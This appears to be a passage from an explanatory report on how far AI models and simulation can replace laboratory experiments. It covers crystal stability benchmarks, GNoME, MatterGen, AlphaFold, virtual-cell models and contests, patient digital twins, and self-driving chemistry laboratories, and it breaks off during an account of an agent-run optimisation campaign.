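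Two features of the test make these scores weaker evidence about experiments. An average error of 0.017 eV is small, but *Matbench Discovery* points out that most candidates lie close to the line between stable and unstable, so even an accurate model can wrongly approve many of them. The leaderboard also scores models against DFT calculations, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce DFT's mistakes. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* defines a "discovery" as a crystal that the model correctly predicts to be lower in energy than its DFT-computed competitors.

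Potentials also become less reliable away from their training data. Merchant and colleagues trained potentials for one lithium compound on simulations at 400 kelvin, then tested them at 1,000 kelvin, where atoms move much further from their usual places. A potential first trained on a huge range of crystals performed far better than one trained only on the 400-kelvin data. Even such broad training data mostly describe perfect crystals, however. NIST's *AI model contributions*, a list of benchmark results from the US standards agency, gives a version of Meta's eqV2 potential an average error of 0.357, presumably in eV, on the energy needed to remove an atom from a crystal. At 1,000 kelvin, an error of that size would make the predicted number of missing atoms wrong by a factor of about 60. Missing atoms often control how fast other atoms travel through a solid, and so how a battery material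 or an alloy performs.

### What a correct energy leaves out

Even with perfect calculated energies, a chemist could not be sure whether a compound could exist, because the hull describes an ideal crystal at absolute zero and chemists make compounds in furnaces at high temperatures.

*Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) compares two oxides that chemists have made, LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃. At absolute zero they are almost equally unstable, at 0.031 and 0.033 eV per atom above the hull. Heating brings the niobium compound closer to stability and takes the gallium compound further away. The niobium compound is not necessarily easier to make, though, because its ingredients release much more energy by forming LaNbO₄ instead. To predict the product, a simulation therefore needs the energy of every competing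 product at the furnace temperature, including those not yet in any database.

Both oxides lie above the hull, and this is common. Schlesinger and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about half of the materials in the main database of known inorganic crystals are unstable at absolute zero, though 90 percent of those lie within 0.067 eV per atom of the hull. Some materials are useful in their unstable form. According to *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026), the form of hafnium oxide that can hold an electric polarisation, which makes it interesting for memory chips, typically lies 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form. A screen that keeps only compounds on the hull would reject it. A screen that accepts everything up to 0.1 eV per atom would keep it, but would also let through many compounds that nobody will ever make.

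Which material forms also depends on speed, because atoms have to diffuse through the solid ingredients and a first speck of the new crystal has to appear and grow. Simulating this directly is far out of reach. One hour in a furnace is about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps of two femtoseconds each, and a computer doing a thousand steps a second would need about 57 million years. Shortcuts can skip the long waits between important events, but the researcher generally needs some idea of which events are important.

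Schlesinger and colleagues tested four AI models that learn from past successes which compounds can be made, using 2,673 hypothetical oxides from a generative AI. They first analysed 2,495 published recipes and found that successful syntheses share two conditions. The target lies near the hull, and some set of ingredients favours it over competing compounds. Only 16 percent of the hypothetical oxides met both conditions. Three of the models classed 50 to 77 percent of all the hypothetical oxides as makeable, including 39 to 66 percent of the very unstable ones, more than 0.2 eV above the hull. The fourth, SynthNN, classed a more plausible 14 percent as makeable, but these included only 40 percent of the oxides that met both conditions.

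Nobody has tried to make these oxides, so the comparison is between two kinds of prediction. Still, the models are weak because chemists seldom publish failed syntheses, so a compound missing from the literature may be impossible to make or merely untried.

### GNoME

GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that Merchant and colleagues described in 2023, is the largest test of simulation as a source of new materials. The team generated more than a billion candidate crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones. They used a neural network to select those likely to be stable, checked the selected crystals with density functional theory (DFT), and retrained the network on the results. Over six rounds, the share of selected crystals that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 percent to over 80 percent.

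The result was 2.2 million structures more stable than the previously known alternatives. When these were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the hull. By 2023, 736 of the structures matched crystals that other laboratories had made independently, which shows that the method can find real compounds. That is about 0.2 percent of the 381,000, but it is not a success rate, since nobody had tried to make most of them. Merchant and colleagues also recalculated a sample with a more accurate functional, and about one in seven of the compounds dropped off the hull. Google DeepMind (2023) announced at the same time that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had used the predictions to guide synthesis. Chemists later disputed the A-Lab's results.

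In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined parts of the GNoME database and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Their main complaint concerns disorder. For example, GNoME's crystal TbSmSeO₂ has terbium and samarium atoms in separate, regular positions. The two elements have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, producing a variant of a known structure.

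Temperature explains the difference. Random mixing increases entropy, and at 1,000 kelvin this lowers the free energy of such a crystal by about 0.024 eV per atom, more than the average error of the best potentials. A calculation at absolute zero omits this effect, so it tends to produce ordered versions of known disordered compounds and classify each as new.

Cheetham and Seshadri also counted about 42,000 entries, or 11 percent of the database, that contain strongly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. When they drew ten entries at random, they found a known counterpart for every one. Ten is a small sample, and even if a fifth of the database were truly novel, a random ten would contain no novel entries about one time in ten. But the crystals in the database as a whole also have far less symmetry than real ones usually do, which is what false ordering produces.

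Merchant and colleagues themselves named entropy, competing crystal forms and synthesis as open problems. A catalogue with many near-duplicates can still be a good starting point, but its 381,000 entries are best understood as compounds that pass one test.

### MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen works in the opposite direction, starting with a property the user specifies and generating a crystal that should have it. The model begins with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually refines it. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory test of a crystal designed this way.

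Researchers used MatterGen to generate 8,192 candidate crystals for each of four target values of bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, or 32,768 in all. Filters for novelty, stability and the presence of oxygen reduced these to 75. Experts chose four to synthesise, and one attempt worked. The product was TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, with its metal atoms mixed at random instead of in the ordered arrangement MatterGen had predicted.

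The target was 200 gigapascals and DFT predicted 222. Four measurements averaged 158, with a maximum of 169. Zeni and colleagues describe the result as within 20 percent of the target, which is true of the maximum, but the average is 21 percent below the target. They prefer the maximum because their powder sample probably contained gaps, which would make it seem softer. That is reasonable, though the measured figure also depends on a quantity they took from DFT.

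The compound may not have been new. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that it has the same structure as a tantalum–chromium oxide first reported in 1971, which appears in the reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty. The two compounds have different proportions of tantalum and chromium, but chemists already knew that these metals mix over a wide range. Juelsholt also reanalysed the published X-ray data and concluded that the sample's real composition was closer to the old compound than to MatterGen's design. The original analysis modelled the atoms as having no thermal motion, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt acknowledges that the new estimate may also be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again.

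The criticism seems right about novelty, and it weakens the one experimental success, but it does not show that MatterGen's designs cannot be made. The model reproduced more than 2,000 crystals that chemists had made but that were not in its training data. This is better evidence that it can propose real compounds than a single synthesis would be.

### Screening, confirmation and synthesis

Simulation has already taken over most of the early screening. No laboratory could have tried 32,768 compounds to find four worth making. Merchant and colleagues used their potentials to look for fast ion conductors, which solid batteries need, among 623 compositions absent from the potentials' training data. The predictions agreed well with DFT, and nobody had to make a sample. It is less clear how many experiments this saves, because without simulation a laboratory would have tried a few dozen promising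 compounds rather than thousands.

Screening more candidates also tends to make the top prediction a larger overestimate. If 10,000 materials all have a true strength of 100, and a simulation's errors are typically about 10 either way, the top-ranked material will have a predicted strength of nearly 140 because its error happened to be large and positive. In the laboratory, its measured strength will be 100. This may partly explain Coley's observation that top-scoring molecules often disappoint. More accurate simulation reduces the effect, but the surest way to find out which predictions were too high is to measure some of the materials.

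Luise and colleagues hope that better functionals will shift the centre of discovery from the laboratory to the computer. This is already plausible for the energies and shapes of small organic molecules, where calculation errors are approaching those of experiments. Simulation is much further from replacing experiments on new solids. Researchers still have to work out how to make the material, make it, and identify the product, and in MatterGen's case two analyses of the same X-ray data disagreed about what had been made. In DeBardeleben's imagined materials search, better simulation would improve the choice of the two compositions that reach the instrument, but making and testing them would take as long as before.

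## How far can simulation replace experiments in biology?

To help a patient, a drug usually has to attach to a protein, the altered protein has to change how cells behave, and that change has to improve the patient's health. Researchers simulate proteins, cells and patients. They have had the most success with the shapes of proteins, and their predictions generally get worse as they move from proteins to cells to patients.

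### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. To measure that shape, researchers usually grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it, or take thousands of electron-microscope pictures of frozen copies. Either method can take months or years.

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It first lines up the sequence with those of related proteins from other species. Two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network turns many such clues into atomic positions. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered a contest whose organisers held back newly measured structures, and its median error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

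AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. Journals require researchers to deposit their structures there, curators check the entries, and all laboratories report the same kind of data in the same format. The archive's managers estimate that replacing an average structure would cost about $100,000, so AlphaFold 2 drew on roughly $17 billion worth of experiments. It is the best example of simulation replacing laboratory work in biology, and it followed half a century of measurements. Google DeepMind has since disbanded the AlphaFold team, and Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* reports that the system had largely accomplished its original task.

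*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, a study led by Thomas Terwilliger, compares AlphaFold's predicted protein structures directly with X-ray data. Many matched remarkably closely, but some differed from the data even where the predictions had very high confidence scores. The differences were generally larger than those between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. AlphaFold 2 also does not account for drugs and other small molecules attached to the protein, chemical modifications or the protein's surroundings. According to Berkeley Lab, working out how a drug fits into a protein still requires experimental data, because the fit depends on the exact positions of the small side groups that touch the drug.

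Another limitation is that AlphaFold usually returns a single shape for a protein, while many proteins work by changing shape, as when a channel in a cell's membrane opens to let sodium through. The archive consists mostly of proteins held still in crystals or ice, so it contains little information about how they move or how long they spend in each shape.

Later models also predict where small molecules attach to proteins. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule correctly (within two ångströms) more often than two popular alternatives on a test set of 428 proteins with attached molecules. It does not directly predict how tightly the molecule binds, which is harder because binding strength, like reaction rates, depends exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an energy error of 1.4 kcal/mol makes the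 predicted strength wrong by a factor of ten.

Boltz-2, a model released in June 2025, predicts binding strength after training on 1.2 million measured values. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compares its predictions for four drug targets with those of a model that takes only the drug molecule as input. The two models agreed for only one target, an enzyme whose test compounds had close relatives in the Protein Data Bank. Agreement doesn't prove that either model is right, but where they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and a chemist would have to measure the binding to find out which.

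The strongest models may be private. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded within Google's parent Alphabet, announced in February 2026 that its system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a benchmark of unfamiliar proteins and molecules. The system also estimates binding strength. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) describes this as a better way to decide which compounds deserve costly laboratory tests. So even this company uses simulation to choose experiments. In November 2026 it was still preparing its first clinical trials.

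### Molecular dynamics

To simulate how a protein moves, researchers use molecular dynamics, which moves the atoms in tiny time steps and recalculates the forces after each one. The steps have to be shorter than the molecule's fastest vibrations, which are in bonds to hydrogen and take about ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). A typical step is two femtoseconds, so simulating one millisecond of motion takes 500 billion steps.

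The table assumes that a good graphics processor takes a day to simulate one microsecond of a small protein's motion in water, which is roughly right for current hardware.

| Event | Typical duration | Steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A side group of a protein rotates | 100 picoseconds | 50,000 | 9 seconds |
| A very fast-folding protein folds | 10 microseconds | 5 billion | 10 days |
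| A protein makes a slow change of shape | 1 millisecond | 500 billion | 2.7 years |
| An enzyme converts one molecule | 0.1 seconds | 5 × 10¹³ | 270 years |
| A tightly bound drug lets go | 10 minutes | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 million years |

These steps have to run in order because each starts from the positions that the last one produced, so a simulation has its own serial depth. Extra processors can share the work within each step, but they cannot start a step before the previous one is finished. The New York company D. E. Shaw Research built a special-purpose computer called Anton for this problem, and in 2010 it simulated a full millisecond of one small protein's motion. Researchers also run thousands of short simulations at once and join the pieces statistically, which works well if the short runs happen to cover every stage of the event.

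Size adds to the difficulty. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* reports that the largest simulations contain hundreds of millions of atoms but cover only short periods of a cell's life. One of the simplest known bacteria takes 105 minutes to grow and divide, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸ simulation steps. Running them would take 17 million years even if the processor could handle a whole cell as quickly as one protein.

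### A whole bacterium

Biologists can skip most of those steps by simulating molecules and their reactions instead of atoms. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) did this for the same bacterium, JCVI-syn3A, which researchers had stripped to fewer than 500 genes. The model tracks where molecules are in the cell and simulates their reactions as random events, with average rates taken mostly from experiments. Linked programs move the DNA and reshape the membrane as the cell grows.

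The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that the team simulated 50 cell cycles, each of which took four to six days on two graphics processors. That is 55 to 80 times as long as the real cell takes. (An older model of a similar bacterium took about ten hours per division on 128 processor cores, roughly as long as the real cell, but it didn't give molecules positions in space.) But Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the new work, says in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that the simulation can deliver the results of hundreds of experiments simultaneously.

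On average, the simulated cycle came within two minutes of the real one. Thornburg and colleagues also reproduced the cell's number of ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) and the lifetimes of its RNA messages. The fit is good, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because imaging data constrained the simulated growth and the team repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments. An earlier version did make a successful prediction. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that the researchers confirmed one of the model's results by adding genes for two nonessential enzymes, which shortened the time between divisions. Other results disagreed with experiment, and the functions of 94 genes were still unknown.

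A human cell has tens of thousands of times the volume of this bacterium and takes about a day to divide. If the computing required grew in proportion to volume and time, simulating one division would take around four million processor-days, or six weeks in a data centre with 100,000 processors. This crude estimate is probably too low, but it suggests that computing power isn't the main obstacle. Nobody has measured most of the reaction rates in a human cell, and biologists don't know what all of its parts do.

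### Virtual cells

Most groups working on human cells train a model to predict the outcome directly, without modeling the mechanism. Their main source of data is an experiment called Perturb-seq. Researchers take many cells, turn down one gene in each using a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and then count the RNA in every cell to see how active its other genes have become. Each cell's counts form a list of thousands of numbers called its expression profile.

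A virtual cell model learns from many such experiments. To predict what happens when a biologist switches off gene A, a typical model:

1. takes the average profile of untreated cells;
2. looks up a set of numbers that represents gene A, learned so that genes with similar roles have similar numbers;
3. combines the two to predict how far each other gene will rise or fall;
4. adds these changes to the untreated profile.

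The larger models first train on tens of millions of untreated cells, which is meant to teach them how genes depend on one another. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested whether this helps by comparing five of these "foundation models" and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules.

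In one test the models had to predict the effect of activating two genes together. They could train on 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and the test consisted of another 62 pairs. The simple rule was to add the separate effects:

predicted profile for A and B = profile for A + profile for B − untreated profile

The rule adds the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If activating A raises a third gene's expression by 1 unit and activating B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5. It therefore cannot predict an interaction, where two genes' combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Every deep model still had a substantially larger error than this rule. The models were also no better at finding interactions than a rule that always predicted no change from the untreated cells. For most of the genes measured, each of three models gave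 the same prediction regardless of which genes the researchers had activated.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that no deep-learning model consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average response to all the genes in the training set at predicting the effects of perturbing single genes absent from the training data. A linear model trained on Perturb-seq experiments in one type of cell made the best predictions for another, while training on untreated cells added little. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but other groups have found much the same. Tests using *Systema*, a method for evaluating these models, also show that simple averages do about as well as established models.

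### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest on this problem. In 2025 it measured the effects of switching off 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, gave more than 1,200 teams some of the results and asked them to predict the rest. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures. Nearly every entry had a larger average error than the baseline, but the scoring rules gave no extra penalty for this, so the leading teams largely ignored that measure. Teams could also raise their score for telling different genes' effects apart just by exaggerating all their predictions.

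The contest became harder in 2026. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that competitors received only untreated cells from six cell lines and a list of genes, with no examples of how those cells respond. Arc argues that this is closer to what biologists need, because many important cells are difficult or impossible to experiment on, such as rare types or diseased cells that won't grow in a dish.

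The new score averages six measures. Each gives 0 for predicting the average response for every gene and would give 1 for repeating the real experiment. If predicting the average response has an error of 10 and repeating the experiment has an error of 4, a model with an error of 7 scores 0.5 because it is halfway between them. This makes the score much easier to interpret, since anything above 0 beats the baseline and 1 would mean that the simulation could replace the experiment.

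The winner, a team from the gene-sequencing company Illumina, scored 0.44. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The median entry in the earlier validation round scored 0.07. So the best models now clearly do better than the average response, but they are less than halfway to replacing a repeat experiment.

The leading teams relied largely on existing experiments. Other laboratories had already switched off 298 of the 300 genes in two common cell lines, and these teams adjusted such results for the new cells. The runners-up combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. The third-placed team, from the drug company Xaira, had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it too combined the model's output with existing measurements.

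The models mostly miss the part of the response that is specific to each type of cell. In Arc's analysis of the top ten validation entries, predicted responses to knocking down the same gene in different cells had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the real figure was 0.55. The winning model also predicted that a typical knockdown would significantly change the expression of about 500 genes. The usual number was 22 to 44, so a biologist choosing genes to follow up from these predictions would have had more than ten false leads for every real one.

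Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, entered a system of AI agents in the same contest, with a researcher steering it through occasional messages. In 34 days the agents ran 4,550 computational experiments and raised their validation score from 0.10 to 0.23. They finished 102nd of 807 in the final test, at a cost of about $7,700. This supports Anandkumar's hope that AI labour can make better simulators. But the contest allowed only two official scores a day, so the agents also relied on their own substitute for the official grader. It was poor at first, with a correlation of only 0.24, and reached about 0.8 after they rebuilt it using the official results. Without some feedback from real cells, the agents would have spent much of the month optimising for an inaccurate score.

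### CellGemma

The strongest recent evidence for virtual cells comes from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained first on 564 million cell profiles, then on responses to 15,905 drugs, gene changes and other treatments. The training emphasizes how each response differs from the average, because predicting the average is easy and gives biologists little information.

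Repeat experiments don't agree perfectly, which limits how accurately any model can predict their results. Across 32 tests with unfamiliar cells or treatments, CellGemma recovered 49 percent of the achievable signal, compared with 33 percent for predicting the average response and 31 percent for the best earlier model of similarly broad scope. The 2025 conclusion that deep models can't beat simple baselines is therefore out of date, at least on this measure. However, the correlation between CellGemma's predicted changes and the measured ones ranged from 0.15 to 0.76 across the tests.

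The team then tested the model on a problem with CAR T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack cancer cells carrying a particular surface protein. CAR T cells fail when the cancer makes too little of that protein. CellGemma screened 15,000 compounds computationally for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells produce more of the protein GPNMB. In the laboratory, some of the chosen compounds increased GPNMB production and helped the CAR T cells kill the cancer, although the effect varied between cell lines. None of these treatments had appeared in the model's training or evaluation data. As with Robin's eye drugs, the number of experiments saved depends on how many hits an expert's list or a random sample would have produced.

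### Patients

A simulation can stand in for part of a patient quite well if biologists understand that part and have measured it thoroughly. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. It contains 300 virtual patients who differ in how quickly they absorb sugar and respond to insulin. A developer can run a new control program on all of them in an afternoon, then go straight to human trials. The simulator can't predict the effects of a new drug that works in some other way.

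Toxicity models have a few accepted uses, which are similarly narrow. Under an international guideline from 2014, a drug company can skip the standard bacterial test for an impurity if two different types of software predict that it won't cause mutations. Simulated heart cells can predict which drugs disturb the heart's rhythm. Elisa Passini and colleagues at the University of Oxford tried this on 62 drugs in 2017 and classified 89 percent correctly, compared with about 75 percent for tests on rabbit hearts. The simulation replaced the animal test, but it still needed laboratory measurements of how strongly each drug blocks the channels that carry charge through the cell's membrane.

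In 2022, US law stopped requiring animal tests before human trials, and in 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs, partly by using computer models. These changes permit simulations as a substitute but don't show that the simulations are accurate. No simulation yet predicts in general whether an unfamiliar drug will damage the liver, which can depend on the immune system and on rare differences between people.

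Digital twins aim at the clinical trial itself. A digital twin is a model of a particular patient, and in trials it usually predicts how that patient would do without the new treatment. The developer trains it on the records of people who received a placebo or standard care in earlier trials. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind from the company Unlearn.AI for the analysis of mid- and late-stage trials. The trial keeps its real, randomly chosen control group, and the statisticians use the twins' predictions to explain some of the variation between patients. The number of patients needed falls to approximately

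n × (1 − r²)

where *n* is the original number and *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial of 400 patients needs 300. Halving the trial would take a correlation of 0.71. Because the control group is real, a bad model saves few patients but doesn't make a useless drug look effective.

Removing the control group altogether is riskier. In 2017 the FDA approved a treatment for CLN2 disease, a fatal childhood brain disorder, after a trial compared 22 treated children with the records of 42 untreated ones. This was reasonable because untreated children reliably lose the ability to walk and talk, so a large benefit would stand out. When patients vary more, or ordinary care has improved since the records were made, a difference between the groups may have nothing to do with the drug. Even when the method works, researchers running a smaller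 trial have to follow patients long enough to see whether they get better.

### Computing power, parameters and mechanisms

These failures have different causes and need different remedies. The failure on slow drug release in the table above comes mainly from a shortage of computing power. The forces between atoms are known fairly well, so a faster computer would bring the simulation closer to the right answer.

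Unknown parameters are a separate problem. Suppose a biologist knows that a cell constantly makes and destroys a certain protein, and counts 1,000 copies. The cell might make 100 a minute and destroy 10 percent a minute, or make 10 and destroy 1 percent. A model can fit the count perfectly with either pair of rates. But if a drug stops production, the protein falls by half in seven minutes with the first pair and in 69 minutes with the second. More computing power would not show which pair is right. To find out, the biologist has to stop production in a real cell and measure the protein at least once more.

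If an important mechanism is unknown, the model leaves it out. Torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, raised "good" cholesterol by 72 percent and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25 percent, which by the theory of the time should have prevented heart attacks. In a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 patients who took it died, compared with 59 in the control group, and Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006. The drug also raised blood pressure, partly by making the adrenal glands release the hormone aldosterone, an effect unrelated to cholesterol. A simulation based on the cholesterol theory would have predicted success, regardless of computing power. About 90 percent of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues note that this is often because the targeted mechanism does not change the disease.

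In principle, enough computing power could also help with missing parameters and mechanisms. A perfect atom-by-atom simulation of a patient would include the adrenal glands' reaction even if nobody had thought of it, because the reaction follows from physics. But the simulation would need the starting arrangement of the patient's molecules, which would be an enormous task to measure, and simulating the bacterium alone would take millions of years. The computers people can expect to build soon would therefore fix only the first kind of failure.

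### Can automated laboratories supply the missing data?

Defenders of fast progress reply that missing data are a temporary problem. If AlphaFold needed an archive of experiments, automated laboratories can produce the next archives much faster than crystallographers filled the first. Illumina (2026) attributes its contest victory to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of gene-switching experiments in more than 200 cell lines, and Recursion, a drug company, already uses robots to photograph treated cells on an industrial scale. In October 2026 a group of US agencies and companies committed $1.8 billion to open data for biological models, according to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026). (The total appears to include more than $500 million of work that the US government had already funded.)

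This is a strong reply where parameters are missing. The experiments don't depend on one another's results, so they can run side by side, and every later project can use the same data. At 1,000 cells per gene, as in the 2025 contest, a billion cells are enough to test switching off each of 20,000 human genes in 50 types of cell. Testing all of the roughly 200 million pairs of genes in a single type of cell would take 200 billion cells, 200 times as many. Models will have to predict most of those results, which is easier because interactions between genes seem to be fairly rare. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found them in about 4 percent of the gene measurements they examined.

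An archive can also reveal mechanisms that nobody was looking for. After the torcetrapib trial, researchers found that the drug made adrenal cells in a dish release aldosterone. Pfizer could have learned this before the trial began from a robotic laboratory that routinely tested new drugs on every major type of human cell. But those tests could not have shown how many patients would die, or whether the benefit to the arteries would outweigh the harm.

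## How does a self-driving laboratory work?

In a self-driving laboratory, each experiment, or each batch of experiments, depends on earlier results, so nobody can write the complete list in advance. A robotic laboratory that tests every gene in every type of cell, by contrast, can work through such a list. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-driving laboratory into automated instruments, the AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the machines and manages the data.

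### Once round the loop

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a reaction gives the highest yield, meaning the percentage of the starting material that turns into the desired product. The laboratory repeats seven steps:

1. **Represent existing knowledge.** The software stores the past results, the temperatures it may try and the quantity it should maximise.
2. **Choose.** An algorithm picks the next temperature, say 90 °C.
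3. **Translate.** Software turns "90 °C" into commands that say which vials to draw from, how many microlitres to take and how long to heat the mixture.
4. **Execute.** Pumps, heaters and robot arms carry out the commands.
5. **Measure.** An instrument records a signal from the product, usually a spectrum.
6. **Interpret.** Software converts the spectrum into a yield and checks whether the measurement is good enough to use.
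7. **Update.** The software adds the yield to its stored results and chooses again.

Translating a biological idea into an experiment a machine can run takes more work than it may seem. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) lists what the idea needs before a machine can test it, including samples, reagents, device actions, quality checks and rules for revising the plan. Mistakes in interpreting results can mislead every later choice. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which a program recorded two failed measurements as very bad results, which biased the search against a promising group of mixtures.

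The hardware comes in two main designs. Compact systems put pumps, reactor and instruments into one device, which makes them easy to control but usually limits them to one kind of experiment. In station-based systems, a robot carries samples between separate machines. The A-Lab in Berkeley, for example, links a powder dispenser, a furnace and an X-ray instrument. Lee and colleagues note that station-based systems are easier to add equipment to but need more complicated software and robotics.

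### Bayesian optimisation

Most self-driving laboratories choose the next experiment by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far. Researchers call the model a surrogate because it stands in for the real reaction. The surrogate gives a predicted yield and an uncertainty for every temperature the laboratory could try.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields. A common version sets the correlation between the yields at temperatures *x* and *x′* to

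ρ = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ controls how far apart two temperatures can be before one says little about the other. Suppose ℓ is 20 °C and that, before any experiment, the model expects a yield of 40 percent at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The first experiment, at 70 °C, gives 60 percent. If measurement error is negligible, the prediction μ and uncertainty σ for any other temperature become

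μ = 40 + ρ × (60 − 40)

σ = 15 × √(1 − ρ²)

Near 70 °C, ρ is close to 1, so the model predicts almost 60 percent with little uncertainty. Far from 70 °C, ρ is close to 0 and the model goes back to 40 percent, give or take 15. With more results, the formulas involve matrices, but the principle is the same.

An acquisition function then scores each candidate. A popular one is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, *b*, if a failure to beat it counts as zero:

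EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The first term depends on how good the prediction is, and the second rewards uncertainty. If the chemist allows three more temperatures, the scores are:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (points) | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement (points) |
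|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 °C | 59.4% | 3.7 | 43% | 1.2 |
| 90 °C | 52.1% | 11.9 | 25% | 1.8 |
| 110 °C | 42.7% | 14.9 | 12% | 0.9 |

The laboratory runs the reaction at 90 °C. Pure exploitation, which always takes the highest prediction, would mean running it at 75 °C, where any gain would probably be small. Pure exploration would mean running it at 110 °C, where the model's prediction is least certain. An experiment at 90 °C is less likely to beat 60 percent than one at 75 °C, but if it does, the gain will probably be larger.

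Suppose the result at 90 °C is 68 percent. The prediction for 110 °C rises to 56 percent and its uncertainty falls to 11 points. The expected improvement over the new best is 0.8 points at 110 °C and almost nothing at 75 °C. If the chemist has required an expected gain of at least one point for each experiment, the laboratory stops. Other common rules are to stop after a fixed number of experiments or when the yield reaches a target.

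The method depends on its assumptions. If the yield really has a narrow peak at 110 °C, then an ℓ of 20 °C makes the model too confident and the laboratory stops too early. In practice the software estimates ℓ from the data, which is difficult when there are only a few results. It can also handle many variables at once, and it can describe catalysts by their numerical properties so that similar molecules count as neighbours. (How many experiments all this saves is the subject of the next section.)

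### The RoboChem-Flex campaign

In July 2026, Möller and colleagues put a language-model agent called La Agente Óptima in charge of RoboChem-Flex, a low-cost chemistry robot. The agent can write programs and operate other software. It normally set up a separate Bayesian optimiser to choose the experiments, rather than choosing them itself.

The task was to use light to attach a trifluoromethyl group (a carbon atom with three fluorines) to a molecule. The robot pushed a 0.65-millilitre slug of liquid through an illuminated tube and into an NMR instrument, which identifies molecules by how their atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. People had chosen the reaction and set limits on the ingredients. A technician also had to confirm that the right vials were in place before the control software would start.

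The operator gave the agent five data files and a written brief, which asked for high yield first and greener conditions second, within 20 experiments. The agent turned this into a search over seven variables: the choice of catalyst and oxidant, the amounts of both, the amount of TFAA (the reagent that supplies the trifluoromethyl group), the light intensity and the reaction time. The operator had asked for any light intensity from 0 to 100 percent, but the lamps had only five settings, so the agent limited the search to those. It also wrote a "green score" that penalised large amounts of reagents and light, and had the optimiser maximise roughly

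(yield / 100)^0.8 × (green score / 100)^0.2

Before using the robot, the agent produced a sample request for people to check. It had converted a reaction time of 30 minutes into 1,800 seconds and replaced the chemical names with the robot's own labels. The first run still failed because the request didn't set the NMR instrument to detect fluorine, and the instrument rejected a timing value that didn't fit its default method. The agent changed the timing value. The operator then noticed the missing fluorine setting and told the agent to restore the original timing.

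The agent chose the first six experiments to cover all the catalysts and oxidants, and the optimiser chose the rest. The table shows seven of the 23 valid experiments. It gives the amount of TFAA in equivalents (molecules of TFAA per molecule of starting material).

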